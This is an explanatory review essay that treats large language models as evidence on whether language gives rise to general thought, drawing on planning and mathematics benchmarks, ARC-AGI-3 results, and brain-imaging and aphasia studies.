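# Language models as evidence on whether language gives rise to general cognition

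## What is the question, and what kind of evidence is a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. People use products built on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write software, summarise documents, work through mathematics and suggest medical diagnoses. Psychologists and philosophers also study LLMs as evidence on whether people think with the help of language or only use it to pass on thoughts they already have. Scholars have argued over this for centuries, but nobody could raise a mind on language alone to find out. Training a language model comes closer to that experiment than anything before it. The experiment is messy, though, and much of the dispute is about how much it can show.

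### How a text predictor comes to answer questions

The philosopher Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, illustrates the training task with the words "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy". A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "dog". It estimates the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The training program compares this estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. To write new text, the model produces a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

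That first and usually largest stage, pretraining, yields a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on sample requests paired with good responses. They often also use people's rankings of its answers to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Many recent models then go through reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) that favours written-out working, called a chain of thought, when it ends in a correct answer.

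Few people in the mid-2010s expected much from next-token prediction. Rothschild writes that a fair guess would have been a system that picked up some grammar and stayed roughly on topic. He imagines a "fluent idiot" that, when asked why different US states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical but doesn't answer the question. The actual results surprised people both inside and outside the field. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that learning to put "morning" after "Good" takes little more than counting. Yet a large enough network with enough text learns the language as a whole, without any machinery designed specifically for language. In the process, it acquires abilities that many researchers took to be preconditions for learning a language, such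 as inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words. It can also do a wide range of practical work.

A language model's training objective explains what shaped it but is a poor guide to what it can do. Natural selection, for example, favoured organisms that left descendants, and it produced humans who can do algebra. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common reply that a model still only predicts words. That reply also overlooks the later stages of training, which have other objectives. But a good answer does not by itself show that a model has an ability. A model that produces sensible chess moves may have been trained on thousands of recorded games. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability, and either can be present without the other.

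### Grammar, use and general reasoning

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. A fluent idiot, with a command of English and almost nothing else, has the first but lacks the second. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It leads an English speaker to say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", making the verb agree with "dogs" even though the singular "bedroom" is closer. It also covers irregularities such as "a beautiful five days in New York", which is fine even though "a days" is wrong. Functional competence is the ability to use language to reason and act in the world. For example, telling a 15-year-old that they can't go to a bar requires knowing about a legal age limit and applying it to this person, neither of which comes from rules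 of grammar.

Mahowald and colleagues wanted to prevent two mistaken inferences: that anything good at language must be good at thinking, and that a model which reasons badly must be a bad model of language. They judged that models had a nearly human command of English form (formal competence) but that their functional competence was patchy. That judgment is now dated, since by 2026 Millière and Buckner could report that leading models matched or beat people on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics, although small changes to a task still sometimes made performance collapse. Lupyan and colleagues doubt that the distinction between formal and functional competence fits the models at all. They argue that a model may well use different internal mechanisms for verb agreement and medical diagnosis, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that its skill at diagnosis owes nothing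 to language.

Domain-general reasoning means drawing sound inferences across many subjects (objects, agents, numbers, causes) and combining them. In August 2024 Rothschild asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. The model answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off the edge unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. The answer is simple, but it combines the shape of the roll, the tilt of the table and gravity. A single answer proves very little, and Rothschild offers it only as an illustration. The case for generality depends on models reasoning this way across subjects and on problems whose answers they could not have copied. Domain-general reasoning doesn't have to involve words. Rothschild suggests that a system able to learn almost any video game with as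 little practice as a person needs would be a good candidate for it.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. Some critics would rely on that claim to object that a system trained only on text cannot reason, because nothing ties its words to the things they stand for. Chalmers argues that we can coherently imagine a being without any senses that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and that no theory of concepts gives a good reason to call such a being impossible. He accepts that its thoughts would be limited in significant ways, and he does not argue that language models think. Rothschild avoids the issue by using "reason" in a thin sense, in which a system reasons if it draws reasonable inferences, whatever its mental states. Comparing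 systems with and without language requires only this thin sense.

### What language might do for thought

One view is that language only communicates thought. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) defend this view in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, mainly with evidence from brain scans and from people who have lost language through brain damage. They argue that language reflects the sophistication of human thinking but does not produce it.

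A more moderate view is that language makes some thinking easier. Someone who says that a bicycle has been stolen leaves out the colour of the lock and the thief's shoes, so a person reasoning from the sentence has far less to sort through than one reasoning from a video of the theft. Rothschild explains the models' success by this compactness. He notes that his explanation is compatible with the finding that no form of thought tested so far requires language. A mind might be able to make an inference without words but make it faster or more often with them. Fedorenko and colleagues also distinguish between language being necessary for thought and being helpful, and they say that anyone who claims it is helpful should specify when it should help and by what mechanism.

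The boldest view is that language makes new kinds of thought possible. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) wondered whether minds with and without language differ so much that "calling them both minds is a mistake". He thought the idea was worth investigating whether or not it held up. He suggested that if a lion learned to talk, we might understand it well but learn almost nothing about ordinary lions, because language would have given it a different mind. Narrower versions of the idea are easier to test. For example, Lupyan and colleagues cite evidence that people who lack number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a society that counts.

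Another view is that language matters because it carries culture. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to draw on what others have found out. They attribute the models' success more to libraries, the Web and the many workers who rate outputs than to the learning algorithm. If they are right, language matters as a channel, and a learner that received the same knowledge another way should gain as much.

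These views overlap more than their slogans suggest. Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that humans would have succeeded as a species without the accumulated culture that language made possible. Lupyan and colleagues treat vocabulary itself as a piece of culture, made up of thousands of useful distinctions that earlier generations worked out and that a child picks up with little effort. They disagree about what words do in an individual mind, and at what age. Language could be important while a mind is developing and dispensable afterwards. If so, we can learn less than it seems from adults who lose language and go on reasoning.

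### Sufficient, necessary, decisive

People who cite language models in this debate often run together three claims which call for quite different evidence.

- Language is sufficient: exposure to enough of it gives a capable learner general cognition. A system trained on text alone that reasoned soundly about unfamiliar problems in many domains would support this. A failure would count against it only weakly, since the learner might have been too small or badly designed.
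- Language is necessary: nothing reaches general cognition without it. One clear counterexample would refute this, and Rothschild names some that he would accept, such as a video-prediction system with no language in its training that showed strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers. Lupyan and colleagues would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using non-verbal versions of the same tasks. A lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence, because it may only reflect what engineers have tried to build.
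- Acquiring language was the decisive step in human evolution. This is a claim about history. Signs that language came first and that other abilities grew out of it would favour it. Signs that several abilities grew side by side would count against it, and so would finding that our ancestors already differed from other apes in some more basic way.

"Sufficient" has two meanings in this literature. When Fedorenko and colleagues deny that language is sufficient for thought, they mean that a person with intact language can still have impaired reasoning, as happens in some genetic disorders and after some brain injuries. The claim about models is about what a learner can acquire from language. A person could acquire much of their reasoning through language and later lose it to an injury that left their language intact, so the clinical cases don't settle the claim about learning.

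None of the three claims establishes another. Rothschild calls the models a "possibility proof" because they show that learning from masses of text can produce general inference in some system, but this leaves open whether it did so in humans. Other theorists begin their accounts of human cognition with something other than language. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, for instance, puts the capacity to share goals and attention before it. Language might also have been decisive in history without being necessary for any individual's thinking, if its main effect was to let knowledge accumulate across generations. The historical evidence is thin, since brains do not fossilise and estimates for the origin of language run from 100,000 to 1,000,000 years ago, according to Fedorenko and colleagues. Language models can make a particular account of human origins more or less plausible, but they can't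 date the events in it.

### Where the experiment is confounded

The most obvious difference between a model and a person is how much text each learns from. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a pretraining corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens, which is not large by current standards. Someone who read one word every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would read about 2.5 billion words. Even at three tokens per word, the corpus would fill well over a thousand such lifetimes. A child learns to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of that amount, so a model's success shows what language can do for a learner that has far more of it than a person does.

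The quantity of training text may matter more because the people who wrote it could already think. The text contains their explanations, arguments and worked solutions, and it divides the world into objects, agents and causes in ways that suit human purposes. Rothschild concedes that models receive these abstractions ready-made, whereas people probably form many of them without words, using their senses and whatever capacities they evolved. A model's ability to reason well may therefore come from language as a medium or from the human reasoning recorded in it, and we can't tell which from its performance alone.

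The text is not all natural language either. The Mellum2 corpus has three broad parts: web and general knowledge, source code, and mathematics. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training on about 12.5 trillion tokens, with the share of science, mathematics, code, computer-generated questions and answers, and material chosen for its reasoning rising as training proceeds. Fedorenko and colleagues report that mathematics and computer code produce little response in the human language network, the brain areas that respond selectively to language. If the brain does not treat code and mathematics as language, it is hard to attribute what a model learns from them to language.

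Finished products are even harder to use as evidence about language, because text is only part of their training. The larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) was trained on 27 trillion tokens of text and then on 3 trillion more in a stage that added images, video and audio; for the smaller model the figures are 26 trillion and 22 trillion. Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of signal, since it rewards results instead of training the model to match what a person wrote. When such a system solves a hard problem, the cause could be the text, the images, the rewards or some combination.

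A base model trained only on text is clearer evidence about language than the product customers use. If the base model can do something, then predicting text was enough to produce that ability. If the ability appears only after later training, that training may have created it or may have brought out something the base model had already learned. Lupyan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for everyday tasks like summarising, because the supervised training involved is relatively small and works only on top of a large base model. Their argument is weaker for reasoning training, which can itself be extensive.

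Base models are hard to test because they don't reliably answer questions, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model continued the text in some other way. Researchers get around this by writing a passage whose natural continuation is the answer. Base models have also become less distinct from finished products, since the Motif 3 corpus includes instruction-like material from the start. A stricter method is to train small models from scratch on text that the researchers control. Millière and Buckner describe experiments of this sort in which the amount and kind of text are closer to what a child encounters. These can test whether a particular construction is learnable from indirect evidence alone. But the resulting models are much weaker, and if one fails to reason, that doesn't show what a stronger model would have learned from the same text.

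## How far does the ability of text-trained models extend beyond language?

The review by Mahowald and colleagues, published in a journal in 2024, describes what language models could and couldn't do before reasoning training became common. They argue from several kinds of test that models had nearly mastered grammar. One kind tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears got 86% of such pairs right, compared with 89% for people. Models also chose the right verb form in meaningless sentences, so they weren't just relying on which words tend to go together.

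Models could recognize that "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" is well formed. But when given that sentence and told that the syntax had improved, they struggled to infer that the semantics had improved too. Mahowald and colleagues examined four abilities that people need for conversation but also use outside language, and found that models' performance was patchy on all four.

- Formal reasoning, which includes logic and arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. GPT-4 did well only while the numbers stayed small.
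- World knowledge. Models stated falsehoods fluently and gave different answers when someone reworded the question. They were weak on everyday facts, perhaps because people rarely write down what everyone knows.
- Situation tracking, or keeping up with who and what is where as a story unfolds. A model might write "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown."
- Social reasoning. Some models did well on stories in which one character moves an object while another is away, and the reader has to say where the absent character will think it is. When researchers added a line in which someone tells the absent character about the move, scores fell below chance.

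Mahowald and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was enough for models to learn the form of language but apparently not enough for functional competence, the ability to use it. They expected further progress to come from specialised training, or from connecting models to other programs such as calculators and planners. They also suggested that a successful system would be modular like the brain, with separate mechanisms for language and reasoning, which engineers might build in or which might form during training. They did not rule out functional competence, because they thought people put so much of their knowledge into language that a model trained only on text could acquire a good deal of it.

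### Planning as a test case

Planning is a good test of these predictions because a computer can verify every answer, early models failed badly, and researchers have given similar problems to successive generations of models.

In a Blocksworld problem, the solver is given one arrangement of blocks and has to list the moves that turn it into another. It may move only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on top of it. Suppose that C sits on A, with B beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal, but it buries A under two blocks. The solver has to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likens Blocksworld to a "path-star" graph, in which several paths lead out from one point and only one reaches the goal. The first step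 doesn't show which path is right, so the solver has to look ahead before choosing, which is awkward for a system that writes its answer from left to right.

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested early language models on such problems. To find out whether a model was working from the rules or relying on familiar talk about blocks and tables, they also changed the names in the problems while keeping the rules the same. One version used misleading words, so that "attack" might stand for picking up a block, and another used random strings. These changes do not affect a conventional planning program, which never uses the meanings of the names. In the February version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading words and one of 600 with random strings. In the May version, GPT-4 solved about 34% of ordinary block-stacking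 problems. Extra training on block-stacking examples did little to improve GPT-3's performance.

Reasoning training made language models much better at planning in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the model solved 97.8% of ordinary block-stacking problems and 52.8% of disguised ones, of which earlier models had solved only a few per cent. It solved 94% of ordinary delivery problems and 52% of disguised ones. An earlier test, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), found that performance fell quickly as the required plans grew longer. The model took an average of 82 seconds on a disguised block-stacking problem, while Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

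Those problems were small, with at most five blocks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. They gave the models no tools and used a program to check every proposed plan. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner, won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

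| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro with random strings is the most informative, but the model might have drawn on strategies from its training data. In four of the eight domains, including block-stacking, the model often identified the well-known puzzle behind the strings in its written reasoning. If that were the main explanation for its performance, the disguise should have hurt it less in those four domains than in the other four. But it solved seven fewer tasks with the disguise in each group of domains.

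Results varied considerably across the eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, which involves managing resources, the model solved 16 to the planner's 31. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle and the most plainly spatial of the eight, it solved 15 to the planner's 22. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. They also use far less computing power, typically needing a few seconds on one processor core where a language model needs a cluster of graphics chips.

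### What became of the predictions

Mahowald and colleagues were largely right about specialised training. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary planning tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, with gains in all eight domains. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning, though the two models probably differ in other ways. Text prediction followed by instruction tuning had not been enough for planning this difficult.

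The prediction that language models would need outside modules was wrong, at least for planning. Connecting a model to a planner was sensible in 2024 and may still save money, but by 2026 a model working alone could match the planner. Researchers need to experiment on the network itself to learn whether separate mechanisms for language and reasoning have formed inside such a model, because they can't tell from test scores.

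It is still unclear whether such training creates an ability or only brings out one that pretraining had left unused. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, describes a small case in which it seems to bring out an existing ability. Base models assign sensible probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but they seem unable to label them correctly, and in preliminary tests they had trouble producing a truly meaningless sentence on request. Fine-tuning on a small set of general instructions appears to bring out the ability to separate grammar from meaning, although the set contains no grammaticality judgments. This case does not show that hard planning works the same way.

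### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

A model may score well on an existing test because it memorized the answers during training. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. This is less of a concern with unsolved problems, which have no published solution to memorize.

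In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. A rescaled grid gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of $n$, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

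The rescaled grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole. The model's proof replaces them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries put many more pairs of points at distance one. It then uses advanced theory to show that suitable number systems exist. Number theorists knew this theory well but were very surprised that it had consequences for a question about points in a plane. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics. External mathematicians checked the proof.

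Mathematicians interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* noted that the model used existing tools in a new way, and that a proof of the conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto attributed part of the model's advantage to its ability to pursue unpromising lines of argument for longer than a person can without being overwhelmed. This persistence is still a style of reasoning, and it joined two fields that few people had thought to connect.

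The second result, from October 2026, concerns how hard it is to solve logic puzzles by computer. In the problem known as 3-SAT, the input is a set of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold, where a statement is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all the conditions at once. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps for $n$ variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that, according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$, so adding a certain fixed number of variables always at least doubles the work. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard.

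OpenAI's model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $m$ is the number of conditions. The exponent still grows with $n$, but in the end more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, which is what the hypothesis ruled out. The algorithm counts the solutions as well as deciding whether there are any. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof, with a slightly weaker bound, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. An internal Claude model found a refutation too, which Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents and which also has a Lean version. People soon wrote simpler proofs.

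The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's parameters, that the algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. This doesn't weaken the result as evidence of reasoning, because the hypothesis was about what happens as inputs grow without limit.

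OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is harder to use as evidence. It settles one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by showing that solutions in three dimensions can break down in finite time. However, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement in September 2026 raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The more the proof relied on that research, the less evidence it provides of what a model can find unaided.

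Progress has been faster than even optimists expected. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and he thought an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs was a distant dream. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he had not imagined that models would find the proofs themselves within five years. He adds that many problems remain unsolved, including whether P equals NP, and he doubts that AI alone will come up with the new techniques needed to settle that question.

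### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games released in March 2026, comes without the definitions and large written literature that a mathematician's problem has. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by acting what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, which designed the games, tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

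Language models at first scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, gives ARC Prize's scores that spring as 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 was at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, according to the ARC Prize leaderboard. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and by mid-November models from Google and Anthropic were also above 97%.

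ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of game levels, the model used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected that a model might solve the games but would need far more trial and error than people. In its notes, the model reduced each game to a compact code, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and ARC Prize does not take the score as proof of human-level generality.

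Performance on these games also shows how poorly one ability can predict another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% and 3.26%.

### Where models still fall short

Despite these successes, the models still fail in ways that are hard to predict. The Yale Review's essay describes systems that outdo people at advanced mathematics but sometimes get elementary problems wrong, and that summarise non-existent books as confidently as real ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts there is an easy fix, because he thinks the models generalise far less well than people do. Because these are examples and an opinion rather than measurements, they are little help in estimating how often the strongest current models fail.

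Some older weaknesses concern ordinary conversation. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. Did Paul get the money? People tend to say no because they take Mary to mean "only if", though in strict logic Paul might have got the €50 some other way. But they take "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. People adjusted their reading to the context, while some models kept to strict logic throughout and others applied the same reading to every sentence. Models built for reasoning did no better than the rest.

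This result is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears. An answer that leaves open whether Paul got paid is unhelpfully literal, but it contains no logical mistake. The sample also ranged from GPT-5 down to small and much older systems, and included none of the leading models of late 2026.

### Why the profile is uneven

Two of the common explanations are about language. One is that text leaves out too much of what people learn through their senses and by acting. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". The Yale Review's essay adds that people actively seek information, while a language model passively predicts the next token. The poor scores in Sokoban fit this explanation, but models did worse relative to the planner in Rovers, which involves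 managing resources, a skill that has little to do with eyesight. A lack of perception also doesn't easily explain why a model answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. ARC-AGI-3 directly tests whether a player can seek out information, and the best models now do this with fewer actions than most people. LeCun and Browning could fairly reply that those models have had much training besides text prediction, so their success doesn't show what language alone can do.

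The other language-related explanation for these failures is that models rely on familiar wording. When Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, several models did much worse. The disguised planning tasks are a more careful test of this weakness because they change the words but keep the logic fixed. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. So the dependence is real, but it has become much smaller in the strongest models, and it can't explain failures on problems written in ordinary English.

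A third explanation concerns memory. Once developers finish training a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so it loses whatever it works out in one task unless something carries it forward. A person doing research for months, by contrast, keeps learning. Memory matters even within a single game of ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. When the software also preserved the model's reasoning between turns, the score at that setting rose to 98.6%. The comparison shows that keeping earlier work helps. It doesn't show that the model had thoughts its notes couldn't express, because ARC Prize can't see the preserved reasoning, which may itself consist largely of words.

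The remaining explanation is that models do best where success is easy to check and reward. This also has nothing to do with language, and it fits the overall pattern best. A program can verify a plan or a Lean proof, so developers can generate many problems and reward correct answers without a person reading them. Writing a program that decides what Mary meant about the lawn is much harder, which may be why models built for reasoning had no advantage on such questions. The explanation isn't complete, since a program can check a Rovers plan as easily as a Spanner plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored very differently on the two. If it is largely right, many of the remaining gaps reflect which skills developers have been able to train easily, and are weak evidence about which kinds of thinking language can support.

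## Are language and thought separate in the brain and inside the models?

A model that writes good sentences and solves hard planning problems may use the same mechanism for both or a separate one for each, and we can't tell which from its test scores. Neuroscientists face the same problem with people, so they scan the brain during different tasks and study people who have lost one ability but kept another. Researchers have now adapted both methods to language models.

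### How researchers find the language network

The human language network lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, but its exact position varies from person to person, so researchers locate it in each participant with a short test called a localizer. While a functional MRI scanner tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, the participant reads sentences and strings of made-up words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". Both involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences than to the made-up words make up that person's language network.

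Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network responds to spoken, written and signed language, and is active when people produce language as well as when they understand it. It responds most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected real words and least to non-words, so it must handle word meanings as well as sentence structure. If people think in words and sentences, this network should be active whenever they think.

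The brain's language network is largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, memory tasks, reading computer code and working out what another person believes. Other areas handle these tasks. The multiple demand network responds to difficult tasks of many kinds, including mathematics and new problems, and the theory of mind network responds when people reason about what others think. Both sometimes lie very close to the language areas without overlapping them.

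Logic is a hard case for this view because logical arguments are built from parts, much as sentences are. For *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned healthy adults while they did several kinds of reasoning. In one task, participants saw that the list 5, 7 had become 7, 5, 7 and had to guess the rule. In another, they judged arguments such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So, the block is not large." To isolate the reasoning, the researchers subtracted the brain's response to an easier version of each task, such as applying a rule the participant already knew. The language network showed little or no response to the extra reasoning. Guessing rules engaged the multiple demand network, while judging arguments engaged areas outside both networks.

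If people used language to the same extent in the easy and the hard arguments, the subtraction would remove the brain activity from that language use. Scans also show only whether an area is active during a task, not whether it is needed. To find that out, researchers study people with brain damage.

### What people can do after losing language

Severe aphasia is the loss of most of a person's ability to use and understand language, usually after a stroke or other brain injury. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, some people with severe aphasia can still do mathematics, plan, find their way around, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes.

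Kean and colleagues tested two such people, who scored at or below chance when asked to match sentences to their meanings. The two got 25 and 26 out of 30 on a standard test of choosing the missing piece of a geometric pattern. They also played the number-list game, which needs no words. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating logic and language*, they solved these problems as well as a control group and could use gestures or a sketch to explain the rules they had found. They didn't attempt the arguments about blocks, which are in English, so the evidence on pure deduction comes only from the scans.

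The opposite pattern occurs in people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, who have some degree of intellectual disability but close to typical language. When each of two abilities can be impaired without the other, neuroscientists call it a double dissociation and take it as good evidence that the abilities depend on separate systems.

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that the structure of languages suits communication. A sentence is harder to say and understand when words that belong together are far apart. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between each word and the word it depends on add up to 13. If English kept its verbs before their objects but moved words like "to" after their nouns, the total would be 20. Languages rarely mix the two orders, and in a sample of 37 languages the distances were shorter than chance would produce.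 Ambiguity also makes more sense in a system for communicating. Thoughts don't seem ambiguous to the person having them, but a speaker can reuse short words with several meanings because the listener can usually tell from context which one applies.

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language "reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought. Their argument from word order and ambiguity is good evidence that communication shaped language, but people could still use language for other purposes. Fedorenko and colleagues note that evolved traits often take on new functions. The evidence from aphasia is much stronger, because if even one person has lost language and still reasons normally, then adults do not need language for that kind of reasoning.

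### Evidence that language changes thinking

Lupyan and colleagues rely more on how people's thinking changes with their access to language than on where language and thought occur in the brain. They cite four kinds of evidence.

- Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with some tasks that involve reasoning about other people's beliefs or about space.
- People without number words struggle with exact quantities, as Spaepen and colleagues found in 2011.
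- Some people with aphasia do badly on reasoning tests that use no words, as Baldo and colleagues reported in 2015. Others find it hard to attend to one feature at a time, for instance to notice that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.
- In experiments with healthy adults, people learn a category more easily when it has a name, or when its parts are easy to name. They learn rules less well when a second task interferes with language, for example by keeping their inner speech busy.

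The findings on aphasia do not necessarily contradict the results from Kean and colleagues. A stroke can easily damage both language areas and the reasoning areas next to them, so people with aphasia will on average reason worse even if the two systems are independent. Fedorenko and colleagues reasonably offer this explanation for the group average, but it doesn't establish that language makes no difference to reasoning. There are few cases of well-preserved reasoning, and a person may be able to solve a puzzle without language but do so more slowly or less often than before.

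Interference experiments can also be interpreted in more than one way. Repeating words under your breath takes up attention as well as inner speech, so a fair experiment has to compare it with an equally demanding task that involves no words. Kean and colleagues believe that the interference results and the group averages from aphasia both have straightforward alternative explanations. The naming experiments are harder to dismiss because they give people a word rather than an extra task and keep the rest of their experience the same.

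Fedorenko and colleagues have another answer for the case of numbers. The word "nine" makes nine objects easier to think about, but so does the numeral "9", and mathematics with numerals does not engage the language network. People may need a symbol, but not necessarily a word. This is a good reply to the claim that people calculate in English, but a weaker one to the claim that language matters for learning, because most children learn what "9" means from adults who are talking to them.

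Both sides cite deaf people who grew up with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that the deprivation does serious harm and that some kinds of reasoning develop late, but they stress that these people can still learn mathematics, work out chains of causes and build rich knowledge of the world. Lupyan and colleagues stress the tasks that remain difficult. The two descriptions are compatible, and we can't tell from either whether the difficulties come from lacking words as tools for thinking, because a child without language also misses conversation, explanations, stories and much of school.

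### An ability can outlive the language that helped build it

Suppose someone learns chess from a book and has a stroke forty years later. She may no longer be able to read the book but still play well, and a scan of her brain during a game might show no activity in the language network. Neither fact would show that reading had nothing to do with how she learned.

Lupyan and colleagues make the same kind of argument about thinking in general. They say that as people become expert speakers, the processing of sounds and grammar becomes specialised and separates from everything else in the brain. We would therefore expect a separation in adults whether or not language helped to build the other abilities. They also point out that separate systems can influence each other. For example, hearing a word can help people see an object they otherwise could not see, though nobody thinks vision is linguistic.

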